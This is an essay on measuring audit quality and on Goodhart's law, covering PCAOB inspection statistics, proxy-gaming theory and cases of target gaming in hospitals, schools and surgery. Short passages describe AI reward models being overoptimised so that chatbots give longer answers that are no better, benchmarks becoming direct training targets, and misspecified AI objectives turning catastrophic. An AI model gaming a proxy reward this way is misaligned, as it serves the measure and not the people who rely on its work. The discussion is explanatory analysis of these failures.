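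Restatements thus have the best support, but they come too late for most purposes. The PCAOB's staffing indicators would be available in time, but these studies barely test them. Researchers mostly test what public databases contain, so neither Rajgopal and colleagues' 14 measures nor those in Aobdia's earlier version include partner workload, training hours or the team's experience. Of the eight metrics the PCAOB adopted in 2024, only restatement history has a close counterpart in either set.

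### Difficult clients

The staffing indicators would be hard to test even with data from inside the firms, because auditors do not assign hours and people at random. Risky clients get more hours and still have more errors. In the invented figures below, an auditor examines 1,000 simple clients and 1,000 difficult ones, and gives most of the difficult ones extra hours. Each cell shows how many audits missed a material error.

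| Clients | Standard hours | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 36 of 900 (4%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Difficult | 20 of 100 (20%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| All | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

Extra hours cut the rate of missed errors substantially for both kinds of client, but someone who sees only the bottom row would conclude that audits with extra hours are twice as bad. Data on partners can mislead in the same way. If a firm gives its hardest clients to its most experienced partners, experience will look harmful. If the best partners are also the busiest, a heavy workload may look harmless or even good.

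The usual remedy is to compare audits of similar clients. Aobdia's model adjusts for the client's size, debts, foreign business, sales growth and number of reported control weaknesses, among other things. This only works for difficulties that appear in a database. If an auditor adds hours because the finance director is evasive, no public record will show the reason. Adjusting for control weaknesses may also remove some of the differences in audit quality that the model is supposed to detect, because a more diligent auditor reports more of them.

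A better test would use extra work that auditors do for reasons unrelated to the client's difficulty. Aobdia and Petacchi come close, because the teams they studied worked harder in expectation of a review. Those teams received better ratings, which alone might mean only that they had tidied their files, but there was also some evidence that their clients' financial reporting improved in the year of the review. I would not use this result to estimate the effect of an extra hour, though, because a review may also change how carefully people work during the hours they already spend.

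Audit fees are the publicly available proxy for audit hours, and they have the same problem. A high fee may pay for more work, or it may compensate the auditor for the risk of being sued over a troubled client. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, describe the earlier evidence on fees and quality as mixed. They separated the premium an auditor commands from other reasons for a high fee, and found that prices varied significantly between auditors. The premium is a more promising measure than the fee itself, because an auditor that can charge more across its business is not just charging for the risk of one difficult client.

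The evidence on training is no clearer. The PCAOB kept training hours as a metric in its 2024 rule, even though it described the research on training and audit quality as "mixed" in the rule's economic analysis. A Board member who objected to the rule quoted that description in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Firm Engagement Metrics Adopting Release*.

### What auditors and investors believe

Because the statistics leave many questions unanswered, some researchers ask people who know audits well. For *Understanding Audit Quality* (2016), Christensen, Glover and colleagues surveyed 93 auditors and 102 investors in 2012. The auditors worked for the four largest firms and two other international ones, and averaged more than 20 years' experience. The investors were also experienced, and many had probably been through an audit as managers.

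Auditors mostly defined audit quality as compliance with professional standards, while investors cared more about the people doing the work. When the researchers asked what influences quality, almost everyone in both groups chose the characteristics of individual auditors. Both groups also named restatements as the most readily available sign of a poor audit. They had more doubts about some of the PCAOB's other proposed indicators. For example, most did not think that lawsuits against an audit firm were related to its quality.

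The investors overwhelmingly believed that firms with fewer inspection deficiencies were better. The PCAOB had tried to explain that its reports do not support this conclusion. Christensen and colleagues worried that investors rely too much on the number of deficiencies because they have little other information.

Only about 5 per cent of the investors surveyed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in auditing. The researchers could not calculate a response rate for auditors because the firms did not say how many they had asked. The six firms and a research board of the Center for Audit Quality helped refine the questions and paid for the study. The auditors emphasized complying with standards, which their employers would probably prefer, though that does not make their answers wrong.

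Opinion surveys are good evidence of how people will interpret a published figure. They can also suggest indicators that researchers would not find in a database, such as whether the team finished its planning on time, which the auditors considered important. But they cannot show that an indicator is valid. Auditors may agree about experience because they have watched experienced colleagues do better work, or because the profession has always taught that experience matters. Researchers also had a plausible argument for using going-concern opinions as an indicator, but the comparison with inspections did not support it. The evidence for restatements is stronger, because it comes from both the survey and the statistical studies.

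### Ten deficiencies in fifty audits

Suppose inspectors review 50 of a firm's audits and find serious deficiencies in 10. The rate is 20 per cent, but another 50 audits from the same firm would probably give a different number. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

A rough 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 9 to 31 per cent. If inspectors drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the firm's true rate.

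Now suppose a second firm has deficiencies in 5 of 50 audits, half the first firm's rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two firms runs from about minus 4 to plus 24 percentage points, so they could well be equally good. Inspectors would need about 200 audits from each firm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 20 and 10 per cent.

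Real inspections cover closer to 50 audits. Brasseur (2024) reported that in 2022 inspectors found deficiencies in 29.6 per cent of the 54 KPMG audits they reviewed, compared with 17 per cent at Deloitte and 9.3 per cent at PwC. If they reviewed about as many audits at the other two firms, chance could explain the gap between KPMG and Deloitte, but the gap between KPMG and PwC is too large for chance to be a good explanation.

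Changes over time need the same caution. *Accounting Today's PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that 10 of 64 inspected PwC audits were deficient in 2024 and 6 of 64 in 2025. The rate fell from 16 to 9 per cent, but the difference is four audits, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 5.

### The audits that inspectors choose

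These calculations treat the inspected audits as a random sample, but most were not chosen at random. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of the 64 inspected Deloitte audits because they looked risky and 12 at random. A team that studies particular topics chose the other 4. The three audits with serious deficiencies were all among the 48 that looked risky.

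None of Deloitte's 12 randomly selected audits failed, but 12 is too few to conclude that its ordinary audits were fine. A firm with deficiencies in 22 per cent of its audits would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 12. Selecting audits for risk also does not always raise the deficiency rate. In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in 9 of the 42 audits selected for risk and 3 of the other 14, which is 21 per cent in both cases.

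If risky audits are worse, the published deficiency rate can be far from the rate for the whole firm. For example, if a fifth of a firm's audits are risky, and deficiencies occur in 20 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, its overall rate is 8 per cent. If three-quarters of the audits that inspectors choose are risky, the published rate will be about 16 per cent. If only half of those they choose the next year are risky, the rate will fall to 12.5 per cent even though the quality of the firm's work hasn't changed.

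Inspectors also choose which parts of an audit to review. At Deloitte in 2025, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits but inventory in only 22. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between firms or years and says a report is not meant to be a "balanced report card".

Risk selection probably distorts the statistical studies less than it distorts comparisons between firms. Aobdia modelled which of 55,736 audits the inspectors would choose, and his results held after he adjusted for this. A larger random sample would be the obvious way to measure a firm's overall record more accurately.

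### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

Recent improvements in inspection results may partly reflect a change in how inspections measure audit quality. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the combined deficiency rate of the four largest firms was 26 per cent in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. With roughly 250 audits inspected a year, the latest fall is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of a chance result at 1 in 14,000, a figure its author had an AI model calculate and then checked.

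The firms may have improved, as they had in the previous year, but the author calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down only to between 14 and 17 per cent. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The author suspects that the Board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. His evidence is circumstantial, namely that the four reports carry dates up to nine weeks apart, where the previous year's all had the same date, and that the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. He concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process.

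Other inspection results do not settle the matter. Flook gives deficiency rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton, the next two firms, in the same year. This is evidence against a general collapse in inspectors' standards, but it does not rule out special treatment for the largest firms. Abroad, the trend went the other way. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers a survey of audit regulators in many countries. The regulators had findings in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected at firms in the six largest international networks, up from 26 per cent in the 2022 survey. They use their own methods, so the survey cannot show whether American audits improved, but it gives no sign of a worldwide improvement by the big networks.

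A researcher who measured audit quality by the 2025 findings could easily credit a new indicator with an improvement that came from the inspectors. Comparing audits within the same year would avoid part of this problem. The four firms' clients can investigate more directly, because the PCAOB allows an audit firm to show a client's audit committee inspection findings that are otherwise confidential. The committee can then ask whether the draft report contained deficiencies that the published version left out.

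## Why an indicator can fail once it becomes a target

An indicator that agrees with inspectors' findings today may stop agreeing with them once audit firms win or lose clients because of it. Researchers cannot tell from past data whether this will happen, because those data were collected under the old incentives. Most people call this problem Goodhart's law, though Goodhart did not write the short sentence they quote for it. The economist Charles Goodhart, the psychologist Donald Campbell and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made different claims, and only some of those claims are reasons to avoid targets.

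### Money, social programmes and examinations

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England around 1970, when economists disagreed about whether the amount of money in an economy predicts spending and inflation. Much depended on whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people want to hold at a given level of income and interest rates, was stable. If it was, a central bank could use that relationship to steer the economy. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls that the Bank's researchers found it quite stable in British data, both for narrow money and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this work as one argument against keeping direct controls on bank lending.

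After the policy changed in 1971, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates. Broad money then grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, although narrow money kept its earlier relationship with them. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the one that failed worst nearly always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

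Central banks had picked the measures with the most stable records, and some of that stability may have been chance, which would explain part of the later disappointment. For Britain, Goodhart himself put much of the blame on the new rules, which changed how banks behaved. Neither explanation requires anyone to cheat. But he added that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation when they see it.

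Campbell (1979), who studied how to evaluate American social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He compared votes with census figures in Chicago, where officials guarded voting elaborately and the census hardly at all, yet people trusted only the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently.

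The sentence people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the growing inspection of British universities. Strathern was restating an idea that Keith Hoskin, a historian of accountability, had taken from Goodhart. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects them to get one.

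Goodhart described a prediction that fails when a government relies on it. Campbell also worried about damage to the activity itself, as when a school drills its pupils for a test and the lessons get worse. Strathern's sentence is about whether a measure still distinguishes good from bad. A measure can stop doing this even if everyone has honestly improved. Suppose a regulator asks for 40 hours of useful training and every audit firm provides them. Training hours then no longer help an audit committee choose between firms, though the audits may well be better. Strathern's wording is also absolute, whereas Goodhart wrote of a tendency and Campbell of a matter of degree.

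### Choosing the luckiest firm

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pressure on a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: noise, extreme values, causal error and adversarial response. They imagine a regulator who cannot see the goal and so accepts only cases in which a proxy exceeds some threshold. A remedy for one of the four problems may not fix another, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

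The simplest mechanism needs nothing more than random error:

M = G + noise

A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had good luck. The regulator selects for both.

Suppose an audit committee chooses the firm with the lowest rate of serious deficiencies. The firms' true rates average 15 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and inspectors review 50 randomly chosen audits at each firm. Chance then adds an error of about 5 points to each published rate, so about half the variance between firms is noise. The best estimate of a firm's true rate is:

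estimated rate = average + k × (published rate − average)

Here k, the share of the variance that reflects real differences, is about 0.5, so a firm with a published rate of 5 per cent has an estimated true rate of 10 per cent. It is still a better choice than an average firm, but its advantage is half what it appears to be.

The remedy is to apply this correction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats noise as the easiest of the four problems, because a statistician who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can allow for it. More data would also help, since 200 audits from each firm would raise k to about 0.8. Punishing firms for misreporting would not help, because none of them has misreported.

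*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether noise belongs in the classification, since any imperfect measure leaves some error, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. The objection is reasonable, but an audit committee that switched firms because of the 5 per cent figure would be just as disappointed, and might wrongly conclude that its new auditor had become careless.

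### Values outside the usual range

A relationship that holds for ordinary values may not hold for extreme ones. Suppose audit staff have always had between 20 and 60 hours of training a year, and those with more training made fewer mistakes. A firm that wants to rank first then gives its staff 300 hours, six working weeks more than anyone in the old data had. Nobody has data on firms that train their staff this much. The relationship may always have been a curve that looked straight between 20 and 60 hours, the only range researchers had seen.

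Sometimes the relationship between an indicator and what it measures changes altogether past a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than those they were designed for. The same might happen with an audit firm's reviews of its own work. A fall in serious findings from 20 to 10 per cent could mean that the audits are improving, but a rate of zero for several years more likely means that the reviewers have stopped looking for problems.

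The correction for noise doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the relationship stays the same. It is safer to stop rewarding the indicator beyond the range of the data. For example, a regulator could count training only up to 60 hours and treat a rate of zero as a reason to examine the reviews. These limits need to be set in advance, because *Embedded Agency* points out that a sharp change at the extremes is harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

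### Changing the figure without changing the cause

An indicator can also predict quality without affecting it. For example, the auditors in Christensen and colleagues' survey considered timely planning important. Suppose punctual teams do better audits, but only because experienced managers both plan promptly and notice errors. If a regulator sets a deadline for planning, inexperienced managers will meet it but still miss errors.

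*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI. Developers train a "reward model" to score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several versions of this mistake, some more harmful than others. If the regulator puts an experienced manager on every team, planning and error detection both improve, so the audits get better. But outsiders can then learn less from punctual planning about which teams are good, because the main difference between the teams is gone. If the regulator only moves the planning date, the punctuality figure improves but the audits don't.

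More data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake, because punctual teams did have better results. The regulator has to find out what happens when somebody changes the indicator. It could impose the deadline on a random half of audits and compare how many errors auditors miss in each half. If there is no difference, the money is better spent on experienced managers.

### Evaluators who respond

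The remaining mechanism involves people who have their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant name one form of it after the "cobra effect", a term from a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

An audit firm that loses clients whenever accounts it approved are restated can respond in at least three ways. It can do better audits. It can refuse difficult clients, who then go to other firms, so its own restatement rate falls but the market as a whole is no better off. Or it can avoid closely re-examining accounts it has already approved. A regulator who sees only the restatement rate cannot tell which the firm has chosen.

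The opponent can also use the other three mechanisms. If an assessor lets an evaluator choose which five of its reports to submit, the evaluator will choose the ones that happened to turn out well, which makes the noise worse. Statistical corrections work poorly here because the error is no longer random.

Assessors can make gaming harder or less rewarding. Adjusting restatement rates for how difficult a firm's clients are reduces the gain from turning difficult clients away. An assessor can also pick the five reports itself, or use a back-check, in which someone else repeats the measurement. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that another researcher doubted it. Using several helps most when gaming one indicator makes another worse, for example when outside inspectors find that a firm has reviewed its own work too leniently.

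In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) recommend using several evaluators with different incentives and giving each benchmark an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless someone has shown that it still works. An expiry date makes sense when those being evaluated can learn to game the benchmark. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the benchmark, which matters if Goodhart was right that authorities are reluctant to see their own targets fail.

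### Measured and unmeasured work

A target can do harm even if the figures are accurate and nobody is trying to deceive. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things. The employer cannot observe effort directly, so it bases pay on the results it can measure. The worker has limited time and energy, so an hour spent on one task makes further work on the others harder.

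Suppose the employer can measure only one of two tasks. A stronger reward for that task brings in more work on it, but some of this work comes at the expense of the other task. Leaving aside the risk that random errors in the measure add to the worker's pay, the best reward depends on:

value of the extra measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If the two values are equal, the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain fixed wages in jobs where the employer has good, objective measures of output and the worker would respond strongly to them. Fixed pay works only if the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus.

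The following example applies the idea to an evaluator with 100 hours to spend. It uses d hours for probing, meaning the search for hidden problems, and p hours for documentation. Probing matters more, and the first hours on either task achieve the most:

quality = 3√d + √p

indicator = √p

The indicator measures only the documentation, because that is all an outsider can see.

Suppose first that the evaluator cares only about quality. It should divide its time so that an extra hour would add the same amount to quality on either task. That amount is about 3 ÷ (2√d) for probing and 1 ÷ (2√p) for documentation. The two amounts are equal when d is nine times p, so the evaluator spends 90 hours probing and 10 documenting. Quality is then 31.6 and the indicator is 3.2.

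Now a regulator adds a reward worth 2√p. The evaluator still cares about quality, but it now maximises quality and reward together:

3√d + √p + 2√p = 3√d + 3√p

Both tasks now count equally for the evaluator, so it spends 50 hours on each. The indicator more than doubles to 7.1, while quality falls to 28.3. The table includes other rewards for comparison.

| Reward | Probing hours | Documentation hours | Indicator | Quality |
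|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 0.5√p | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 31.3 |
| 2√p | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 28.3 |
| 8√p | 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| Evaluator cares only about the indicator | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Anyone who watches only the indicator will see an improvement in every row. The evaluator hasn't falsified anything, and its documentation is better than before. A back-check of the documentation would confirm the score but miss the decline in probing.

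The smallest reward lowers quality by only about 1 per cent. Near the best division of time, moving an hour from probing to documentation does little harm, because the hour is worth nearly the same on either task. Larger rewards do more harm because the evaluator gives up increasingly valuable probing. This supports keeping rewards weak when important work goes unmeasured, and suggests that publishing a figure for information is less dangerous than using it to decide who gets the contract.

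### Why correlation is not enough

The economist George Baker argued that an indicator is a good basis for reward if the effort that raises it also raises true quality. A correlation between the indicator and quality doesn't show this, because the two may rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to effort.

Suppose that the quality of an audit depends mostly on how well the client keeps its records and a little on how much testing the auditor does. A score for tidy audit files also depends mostly on the client's records, and a little on how much tidying the auditor does:

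quality = client's records + testing

tidiness score = client's records + tidying

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for clients' records and 1 point each for testing and tidying, and that all three vary independently. The correlation between tidiness and quality is then 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99. Few researchers will find a better indicator. But if a regulator rewards tidiness, auditors will tidy their files more, and quality will not change.

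A second indicator depends on testing and on luck, which also has a standard deviation of 10 points. This indicator's correlation with quality is only about 0.01, so researchers would almost certainly reject it in a statistical study. But an auditor can raise it only by doing more testing, and each extra unit of testing raises quality by the same amount.

A practical drawback of the second indicator is that the reward for a single audit would depend mostly on luck. Averaging over 100 audits would reduce the effect of luck to about 1 point, the same size as the usual differences in testing. The average could then be a workable basis for reward, at least for a large firm.

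The studies of audit indicators mostly measured how the indicators correlate with audit quality. Aobdia found that restated accounts more often had deficient audits. This helps identify poor past audits, but it doesn't show that a firm under pressure to avoid restatements will do better work. His study with Petacchi comes closer to Baker's test because it followed what happened when auditors put in extra effort, though they were responding to an expected review rather than a reward for reaching a particular figure.

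### When a target still helps

Not every target is harmful. The evaluator in the 100-hour example divided time well before the target was set, and did important work that nobody measured. If either condition changes, a target can do some good.

Suppose probing contributes little, so that quality is √d + 0.5√p, where d and p are the hours spent on documentation and probing. An evaluator who cares only about the indicator still spends all 100 hours on documentation and reaches a quality of 10. The best possible result is 11.2, so the evaluator achieves most of it by pursuing the target.

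A poor starting level has a similar effect. In the original example, an evaluator that would do 5 hours of work without a reward, and divide them in the best way, produces a quality of 7.1. If a reward for documentation persuades it to work 100 hours, quality rises to 10 even though it does no probing. This is a wasteful way to get a small improvement, and the same reward would badly damage the work of a conscientious evaluator. It may therefore be better to set a minimum that catches the worst evaluators and give no credit for exceeding it.

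An indicator may also be close to the goal. If an outsider could see some of the probing and used 2√d + √p as the indicator, an evaluator who cared only about its value would spend 80 hours probing and 20 documenting. Quality would be 31.3, almost the maximum, even though the indicator gives probing too little weight. A rough measure of all the important work can therefore be a better target than an exact measure of one part.

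El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how hard people can safely push an imperfect measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The tail describes how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Harm is more likely when the tail is long.

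In the earlier example of deficiency rates, very large errors are rare. If true rates and errors both follow a bell curve, about half of any firm's apparent advantage is real, however large it is, so choosing a firm with a better figure always helps on average. But suppose that one firm in 100 reports a figure that is wildly too good. The chance that a buyer's list includes at least one such firm is about 5 per cent if the buyer compares 5 firms, and over 99 per cent if the buyer compares 500. A buyer who picks the best of 500 will therefore probably choose a firm with a wildly wrong figure. If these firms are otherwise typical, the buyer gains almost nothing from the long search. If they also tend to do worse work, the buyer would have done better to choose at random.

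Whether errors are related to quality therefore matters, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to cases where the two are not independent. Other work concerns goals that the measure leaves out. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as formalising the idea that leaving some of people's preferences out of an AI system's objective can be catastrophic when the system makes optimal use of its resources. The last row of the 100-hour table shows the same problem on a small scale, where probing falls to zero when it no longer counts.

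An audit committee puts little pressure on an indicator just by choosing among half a dozen firms. The firms may put more pressure on it, because they can try many ways of improving the figure and keep whichever works. The pressure can be stronger still in AI. Gasser and colleagues point out that a benchmark can become a direct part of what a model is trained to maximise, in which case nobody has to work out how to game it.

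## What happened when indicators carried consequences

Theory predicts that people will try to improve a figure once it carries a reward, but it cannot predict how many will cheat or whether the service will improve despite the cheating. Hospitals, schools and audit firms have faced targets with penalties. The best evidence comes from public services, because researchers there had records covering nearly every patient or pupil.

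### Eight-minute ambulances and four-hour waits

From 2001 the English health department published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service trust, a public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror". Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, and managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened in England without the ratings.

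Reported performance improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, although more people were using these departments. A 1996 target required ambulance trusts to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. In March 2003 almost nobody on English waiting lists for planned admission had waited more than 12 months, according to official figures, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

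Some ambulance trusts appear to have done it by altering their records. The health service's inspectorate found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. If crews record their times honestly, the number of responses should fall gradually as the times get longer, with some random variation. At these trusts, the records instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it.

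Suppose a trust answers 400 life-threatening calls, 270 of them within eight minutes. That is 67.5 per cent, so it misses the target. Judging by the rest of the distribution, about 60 responses should fall in the eighth minute and 50 in the ninth. If the records show 95 and 15 instead, somebody has probably recorded 35 ninth-minute responses as eighth-minute ones. The trust then reports 305 responses within eight minutes, or 76 per cent, and meets the target.

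Crews who know the limit may drive faster, so bunching below it isn't always proof of false data. But nobody can control a journey to the second, so faster driving should shift times by varying amounts and leave no sharp spike. In emergency departments, by contrast, staff can see how long a patient has been there and hurry those who are close to four hours. Waiting times there also peaked at the limit, though the peak was much less pronounced, and I would guess that a good part of it came from staff actually hurrying patients.

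Trusts also found ways to meet targets without falsifying times. Surveys by the British Medical Association reported that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the department was measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and one response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

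The worst documented harm was at a large hospital with a target for new eye patients. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards it. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The appointment figures were presumably accurate, so an auditor who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

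Surveys of emergency patients, whose answers hospitals could not edit, suggest that some of the improvement was real. In 2002–03, most hospital trusts officially saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure was 77 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would favour hospitals more in the later survey. The eight-point gain in the surveys is therefore probably real, although the official figures remained much too high.

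The trusts supplied most of the data behind the ratings, and nobody systematically audited it. In spot checks at 41 trusts, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Across the inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed their figures. These inquiries covered different targets and looked for different things, so the range is not a good estimate for the whole system. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers had little wish to look harder because they wanted to announce success. Goodhart had said much the same of authorities that set themselves targets.

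### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Pupils in Chicago's public elementary schools took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every May. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the results to see how a child was doing. Then the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that stayed on probation could lose its whole staff. Pupils in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up.

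Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes in which a teacher or administrator had probably changed the answers, and used two clues. Real learning mostly lasts, whereas a score that someone else produced disappears when the pupils take next year's test. So the first clue is a large gain followed by a small gain or a loss:

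score swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

The ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain in the city to 1 for the largest. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 this year and an ordinary 0.50 the next, which gives 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other clue is an unusual pattern of answers within a class. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions on many answer sheets. In one suspicious class, a large group of pupils had given identical answers to consecutive questions in the middle of the test. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils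 got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Either clue can appear in an honest class. The two were barely related in most of the data, but extreme score swings were suddenly much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating. Suppose 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers, and the trend among ordinary classes predicts that 60 of them will have extreme swings. If 160 do, the estimate is that 100 classes cheated. The method does not identify which 100, and it relies on the assumption that, without cheating, the weak relationship seen in ordinary classes would also have held among the most suspicious ones.

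On this basis, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred on any given test in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes, depending on where they set the thresholds. Pupils took four tests, and between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes cheated on at least one of them each year. Their headline figure is 4 to 5 per cent, which they consider a minimum. To test the method, they altered some answer sheets themselves. The method detected only 4 per cent of classes in which they had corrected three answers for a quarter of the pupils. It wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced large gains honestly.

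In 2002 the district let them test the method with a back-check, in which they gave over 100 classes another exam a few weeks after the first, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how many points each group had gained in reading since the previous spring. A typical class in the city gained 14.3 points.

| Classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
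| Probably cheating, with large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Probably cheating, to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the good teachers' classes kept their gains, while the classes of teachers suspected of cheating lost more than half of theirs. Jacob and Levitt chose the classes before the retest, so they could not have adjusted their method to fit the result.

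Cheating also responded to the incentives. After the 1996 reforms, it became more common in classes with weak pupils but did not change significantly in classes with strong ones, where the new rules posed little threat. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the probability of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. These are increases of about 40 and 60 per cent relative to the average rate of 1.1 per cent on the same strict definition. The threat alone seems to have been enough, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years and the promotion rule did not affect teachers' pay.

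Teachers also cheated more when they had more opportunity. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. Cheating was much rarer in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to handle two different sets of answers.

Even allowing for cases the method missed, most classes probably did not cheat in this way, and secure handling of the answer sheets would inexpensively prevent much of the cheating. But it would not prevent the practices found in other studies that Jacob and Levitt cite, in which schools moved more pupils into special education, gave pupils more calories on test days, or suspended disruptive pupils during testing.

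### Surgeons' death rates

Surgeons can improve their published death rates by operating on healthier people. New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. These publications became known as report cards. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examined a patient could still notice risks that the data left out and turn that patient away.

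Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Eighty have a 1 per cent risk of dying and 20 are very ill, with a 6 per cent risk, so on average 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 patients die. If the surgeon replaces ten of the very ill patients with ten whose risk is 1 per cent, the average falls by a quarter, to 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, although the surgery is no better. The published, risk-adjusted rate will also fall if the adjustment misses what made those ten patients risky. Some of the ten may die for lack of an operation, and their deaths will not appear on any surgeon's report card.

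In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) counted the patients who did not get surgery by following elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Many such patients are candidates for a bypass, but surgeons cannot decide who is in the group because the patients arrive as emergencies. Dranove and colleagues compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same period.

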